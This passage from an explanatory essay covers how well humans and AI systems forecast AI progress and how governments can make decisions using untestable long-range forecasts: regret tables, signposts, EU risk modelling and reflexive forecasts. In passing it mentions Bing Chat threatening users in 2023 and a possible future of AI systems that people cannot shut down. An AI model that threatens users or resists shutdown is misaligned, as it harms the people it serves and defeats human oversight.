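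This suggests that the dates contained little information about AI. A prediction 20 years out is near enough to interest people, and the forecaster won't soon be proved wrong. But the pattern doesn't show that human-level AI is far off. Someone who had predicted it "20 years from now" every year since 1950 would have been wrong for decades, but would be right when it really was 20 years away.

Research on politics gives a rough idea of how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead. Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* that experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) later examined much longer-range forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, participants had estimated the chances that countries would acquire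 nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years.

Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy on border changes also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead. Expertise can therefore improve some forecasts made decades ahead. But the researchers chose things that rarely change, to give forecasters a fair chance, and advanced AI could change things quickly.

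### AI forecasters

AI systems can also make forecasts, and they have improved fast. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 questions about future events, which software generates and regularly replaces. A model can't have memorized the answers, because the events haven't happened yet. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

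Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that LEAP's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human standard by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. By July 2026, the leading systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

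Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and rarely updated their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026.

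Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. On questions that came with a prediction market's price, an older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entrants scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that copies a good market will look skilled, but only on questions that have such a market.

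Metaculus avoids some of these problems by having people and AI systems forecast the same new questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the method. Ten professional forecasters have three days to answer each question and can discuss it. The organizers hide their answers from the bots, then compare the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which they choose using separate questions. On a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bots' score is

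100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A negative score means the professionals did better than the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20, roughly the score for giving 41% to an event that the professionals gave 50%. In the spring of 2026, they averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer, which is like giving 49.9% instead of 50%. The summer difference was far too small to distinguish from chance.

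Human professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked every forecaster individually. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12. But AI can now give an organization a quick forecast about the next few months that is about as good as a professional team's.

### From next quarter to 2050

Spring questions on Metaculus covered events such as Tesla's deliveries in the first quarter, and all of them resolved within about five months. Over that period, a forecaster can do well by gathering the latest news and assuming that most things will stay the same. Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo. But a feature of the economy with a 2% chance of changing each quarter has a 98% chance of lasting through the next quarter and only a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of lasting 25 years. Assuming that most things will stay the same would therefore be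 a bad way to forecast employment in 2050.

Conditional forecasts are another weakness of AI systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement, but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts. A better test is due in a few months.

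Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy would have. Imagine that unemployment has a 20% chance of surging, and that the government has a 60% chance of restricting AI if it surges and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that the restrictions have no effect on jobs. Unemployment then surges in 60% of the futures with restrictions and 10% of the futures without them. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would report these numbers, and a careless reader would conclude that restricting AI destroys jobs, when the two are correlated only because a surge makes restrictions more likely.

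A forecaster could ask what would happen if the government imposed restrictions regardless of unemployment, but nobody can observe the answer in the real world. Alexander describes an attempt to test such forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to check forecasts of that decision's effects. Such tests could show whether an AI can tell cause from correlation. They would be weaker evidence about forecasting advanced AI, because the rules of Freeciv stay the same.

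Like people, AI forecasters are also weak at forecasting AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

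## How should decisions use forecasts that cannot be tested in time?

A government deciding whether to prepare for a sharp fall in employment can't wait to see which forecasts for 2050 come true, and forecasters' success on short-range questions hasn't shown whom to trust about the long run. The government could estimate the probability of the fall and weigh that against the cost of preparing, or it could look for a plan that works reasonably well whatever the probability is. It faces the same choice about human control of AI, where people disagree about whether policy should use such estimates at all.

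### Are the probabilities worth using?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should ignore estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk with data on similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable cases and no reliable theory. They can multiply the probabilities of separate steps, as Carlsmith did, but each probability is still a guess, and the guesses vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

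Track records can't show who is right. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million resolved questions to show reliably which forecaster is better using a logarithmic score, and a trillion using the Brier score. So someone could greatly exaggerate tiny risks and still keep an excellent track record for life.

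They also think a government has to justify restrictions to the people it restricts. If it stops a company from releasing a model openly, it needs a better reason than forecasters' hunches. They do think policy can use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check.

Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can inform policy even for unprecedented events. One of her reasons is that they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. People can do this with forecasts about next year's AI systems but not with forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to score them if it happened.

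A better reply is that a government can't avoid making an estimate. Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. It is worth its cost if the chance of the catastrophe is above

cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × damage) = 2 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.4%

An official who rejects the measure because the probability is unknowable makes the same choice as someone who thinks the probability is below 0.4%. The official only needs to judge whether it is above or below 0.4%, not estimate it precisely.

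This reasoning becomes dangerous when the damage is close to unlimited. If the official enters $1,000 trillion instead, the measure pays for itself at any probability above 0.0004%, and nobody can tell whether the risk is that high. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. They favor policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they expect restrictions on AI development to make a catastrophe more likely. A reader commenting on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. The objection is sound, and both sides still need policies that don't depend on a single risk estimate.

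One problem is that a single probability hides how much the forecaster doesn't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star and at most four do, so Lohn assigns a star a *belief* of 1/6 (the evidence for it) and a *plausibility* of 4/6 (one minus the evidence against it). If you had to give one probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

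Two experts who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% may mean different things. One may think the evidence points 25% towards a catastrophe and 75% away from it. The other may assign 0.1% to evidence for a catastrophe, 0.3% to evidence against it and 99.6% to ignorance, which gives the same one-to-three ratio of evidence for and against. Lohn wants officials to ask separately how strong the evidence is on each side. The answers would help officials decide whether to pay for more research, but they would still have to decide what to do until the research is finished.

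### Acting before the evidence is complete

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an *evidence dilemma* for governments. AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no specific policy recommendations.

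The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two approaches that might ease the dilemma. In the first, a company or government chooses precautions in advance and takes them if new evidence of danger appears. In the second, a developer must provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, so a lack of evidence delays the release rather than the precautions. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing risks as their models improve. Some of these plans contain "if-then" commitments of the first kind, but most such efforts are voluntary.

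The amount of evidence available also depends on what governments require companies to disclose. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that have already happened than unprecedented ones. A government that won't require disclosure until it has evidence of harm may therefore wait a long time. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research as a way to delay regulation. This is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, though it doesn't make the request wrong.

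Some researchers want strong evidence of risk before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. That is compatible with acting on weaker evidence in other cases if the standard of evidence rises with the harm a policy would do if it proved mistaken. A rule that companies must report serious incidents is cheap and easy to repeal, so it needs little evidence, while a ban on training larger models needs much more.

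### Testing plans against many futures

Planners usually decide what is most likely to happen and then choose the best plan for it. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed working in the other direction. In their method, *robust decision making*, planners:

1. List the plans they could adopt.
2. List many possible futures, often thousands, which a computer generates by varying the assumptions.
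3. Calculate how each plan would do in each future.
4. Find the conditions under which the most promising plan fails.
5. Revise the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again.

The result is a plan that does acceptably in most of the futures and a description of the ones in which it doesn't. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a study that used the approach to evaluate British state support for nuclear power. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that governments can't base their policies on a single forecast of AI progress through 2030.

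A small example has two futures and three plans. In the fast future, AI takes over most office work within five years, and in the slow one it takes thirty. The government can wait, prepare fully by building a complete system of income support now, or prepare in stages by passing the law and building the payment software now, then adding staff and money if jobs start to disappear. The losses here are invented and are in billions of dollars. A plan's *regret* in a given future is how much more it loses than the best plan for that future.

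| Plan | Loss, fast future | Loss, slow future | Regret, fast | Regret, slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Full preparation | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Staged preparation | 35 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

Staged preparation has the smallest maximum regret, even though it isn't the best plan in either future. The government can work this out without estimating how likely each future is.

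A decision-maker willing to assign a probability, p, to the fast future can also compare expected losses. The expected loss is 100p for waiting, 20 for full preparation, and 35p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 30p, for staged preparation. Staged preparation has the lowest expected loss when p is between 5/70, about 7%, and 50%. Waiting is best below that range, and full preparation is best above it.

A rough probability is therefore enough. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists, superforecasters and the public all gave rapid AI progress a chance between 13% and 18%. If rapid progress were the fast future, all three groups should choose staged preparation, and the government would gain nothing by finding out which group was right. But forecasters sometimes disagree too much to support the same choice. If the fast future were an AI catastrophe with losses like these, the Forecasting Research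 Institute's worried group, which gave it a 20% chance, would prepare in stages, and its skeptical group, which gave it a 0.12% chance, would wait.

### What the table hides

Every loss in the table is a judgment. If hiring staff took longer than the government planned, for example, staged preparation might lose 60 in the fast future instead of 35. Its largest regret would then rise to 40, twice that of full preparation, and it would have the lowest expected loss only when p is between about 11% and 27%. The government could reduce this uncertainty by rehearsing the expansion in one region, which would probably help more than another survey about when AI will arrive.

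Regret also depends on which plans are being compared. Under the original losses, an official might add an emergency program that immediately offers everyone a public salary and loses 5 in the fast future and 60 in the slow one. The best possible result in the fast future is now 5, so the largest regret for staged preparation rises from 15 to 30, while for full preparation it stays at 20. Full preparation now has the smallest maximum regret, even though the emergency program's own maximum regret is 60 and the other plans' losses haven't changed. Comparing expected losses avoids this problem, since staged preparation still beats full preparation whenever p is below 50%, but it requires a probability.

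Futures missing from the analysis are harder to deal with. Neither future in the table includes AI systems that people can't shut down, and income support would do little about such systems. Leaving that future out has the same effect on the choice as giving it a probability of zero. Generating ten thousand futures by computer doesn't help if they all start from the assumption that people stay in control. Planners can pay critics to look for futures in which the preferred plan fails badly, though the critics may overlook the same futures.

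### Knowing when to change course

Staged preparation works only if the government notices in time which future it is in. In a 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing signals that suit each policy. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Labor policies can respond to measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity, but retraining programs and benefit systems take years to build, so the government has to build them in advance. Some investments, such as hiring technical experts and tracking AI's abilities, are worth making however quickly AI advances.

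Planners should reconsider a long timeline if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects on its own or more than half of AI research is automated.

A signal also has to come early enough to act on. Say a payment system takes two years to build, and the government wants it ready when AI can do a month of work (167 hours) on its own. If AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do, doubles every seven months, it grows about 11-fold in two years, so work should start when the horizon reaches about 15 hours. If it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold, and work should start at 2.6 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, so on the faster trend work should have started before then. A government that waits until AI can do month-long projects would start about two years too late.

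Sarma and colleagues advise against treating signals as "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people argue about what they mean when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, without any single milestone changing policy dramatically. That record also supports using automatic triggers, because officials who haven't committed to anything can always find a reason to wait. A government could compromise by letting the signal start a review with a deadline, after which officials must act or publish their reasons for not acting.

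They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions about policy. A minister can't tell from a 20% chance of mass unemployment whether a particular program would lower it. Separate forecasts of how likely mass unemployment is if the government adopts the program and if it doesn't would be more useful.

### When regulators ask for a risk model

European regulators already want developers of the most advanced AI models to estimate large-scale risks that nobody can test in time. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" methods to estimate and model these risks. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop with 22 experts. They report that the code doesn't define "state of the art" and that experts have no consensus on what it means. California law is more specific about the outcome, defining catastrophic risk in terms of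 more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it also leaves the method largely open.

In the first of two leading proposals, modelers break a scenario such as a cyberattack into parts: how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. They estimate each part from historical data, then use test scores and expert judgment to estimate how much AI changes it. Repeated simulations turn these estimates into a range for yearly damage. In the second proposal, modelers draw a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. They use it to estimate whether a risk has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as pausing a release.

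Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which can make a risk look far too small. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a novice with AI has a 50% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If an AI that is good enough for one step is good enough for all five, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Modelers could estimate the correlations between inputs, but ten inputs have 45 pairs, and there is little data on any of them.

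Modelers also can't include every way that AI might cause harm, so participants thought many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can't show that a risk is under a legal limit, but it can help a company choose between precautions, because two models with different estimates of the total damage may both show that the same precaution prevents the most.

Nobody can check the totals against outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can check some of the parts. For instance, a trial that measures how much AI helps novice hackers could test the 50% in the example. Modelers can also list their assumptions and revise the model whenever new evidence contradicts one, instead of once a year. Until regulators define acceptable methods, though, a developer could choose the method that gives the lowest total. Partly for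 this reason, workshop participants wanted independent evaluators and objected to letting one organization both help a developer and audit it.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can also affect the events it predicts, which is known as *reflexivity*. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chipmakers began to treat this trend, Moore's law, as a target, and their industry association used it as a baseline for planning research and investment. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up.

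Forecasts of rapid AI progress may be self-fulfilling. Investors who believe them pay for data centers, and the extra computing power speeds up progress. A trend line that has been accurate for years may have held partly because people believed it, and it could fail if they stopped believing it.

A warning can prompt action that makes the warning inaccurate. Suppose AI agents have a 40% chance of causing a major blackout next year if the government does nothing, and a 5% chance if it restricts their access to the power grid. The government will impose restrictions only if the official forecast is above 20%. Any forecast above 20% therefore lowers the chance to 5%, and any other forecast leaves it at 40%, so no number the forecaster announces can be accurate.

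Scoring makes this problem worse because it can penalize a forecaster whose warning prevented a disaster. If the forecaster says 40%, the government acts and no blackout happens, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.16. A rival who said 5% scores 0.0025 and looks much better. Yet if the government had listened to the rival and not acted, the chance of a blackout would have been 40%, eight times the rival's forecast. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, observes that people often make predictions to shape the future. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, we can't tell from a score whether the warning was effective, mistaken or insincere.

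Conditional forecasts solve part of the problem. A forecaster can give a 40% chance of harm without restrictions and a 5% chance with them, and both numbers can be right whatever the government does. But only the forecast for the option the government chooses can be scored. A forecaster who wants restrictions could therefore say 90% instead of 40% to persuade the government, and if it adopts them, the 90% forecast will never be scored.

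For small decisions, a government could recover some of this evidence by making a few of them at random. For example, it might randomly choose which local offices give AI agents access to their records, so that forecasts for both options could be checked. It couldn't reasonably do this with a decision that might cause people to lose control of AI permanently.

A conditional forecast can also change events without changing the policy. Grid operators who read that the chance of a blackout is 40% without restrictions may install their own safeguards, which would lower that chance. The forecaster could add the operators' response as a condition, but each added condition makes it less likely that anyone will be able to score the forecast.
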